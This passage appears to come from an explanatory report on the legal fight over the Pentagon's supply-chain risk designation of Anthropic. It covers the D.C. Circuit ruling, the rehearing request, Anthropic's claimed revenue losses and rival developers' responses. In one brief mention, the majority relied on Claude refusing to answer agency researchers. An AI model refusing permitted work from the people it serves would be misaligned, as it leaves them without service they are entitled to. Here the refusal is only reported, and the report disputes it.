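The majority also considered the Pentagon's fears reasonable on the evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin, by contrast, had described the second incident as a question from one executive about a use the company did not object to. The majority gave the defence secretary the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake.

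The two courts also disagreed about speech and procedure, on much the same facts. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before the designation, but called the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 act also requires malicious intent.

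The majority's reading of the law could apply well beyond Anthropic. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Almost any complex product would meet that definition. For example, a drone maker whose software prevented flights near airports would be controlling its product in a way the army might dislike. The Pentagon would still have to show a reasonable security concern, but the majority did not set that standard very high.

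Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. But those three cases were chosen because the court reversed them, so they are weak evidence of how often it declines to step in. The court had not announced a decision on rehearing when Morse wrote on 20 November.

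For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, so Anthropic can still lose its defence business. According to Mondaq, though, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The courts have stopped the government from enforcing the ban across all agencies and the order against commercial dealings with Anthropic, the measures most likely to cripple the company.

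The courts took 27 days to suspend the broad measures and six months to reach a judgment on them. That was fast enough to keep a company from losing its customers.

### What it cost Anthropic, and how other developers responded

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These were forecasts of what would happen without an injunction, and the company had an interest in making them large. The government offered no evidence against them but pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

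The losses Anthropic could document before the injunction were smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several agencies cut off access within hours of Trump's order, and the Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Even the whole $200 million agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the Pentagon's leverage was mainly over Anthropic's other customers and suppliers.

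Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon instead. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his description is not good evidence of how effective the safeguards were.

Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations, former judges and retired military officers also filed in support. In the California case, trade groups warned that the government might treat their own members the same way. Developers who saw what happened to Anthropic may now accept the Pentagon's terms without arguing in public, though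 nobody has measured this effect.

The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because it could buy similar models from other companies. A government would not have that option if only one developer were close to superintelligence. It would need something closer to Hegseth's other threat, which was to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. Hegseth never carried out that threat, so no court has ruled on whether he could.
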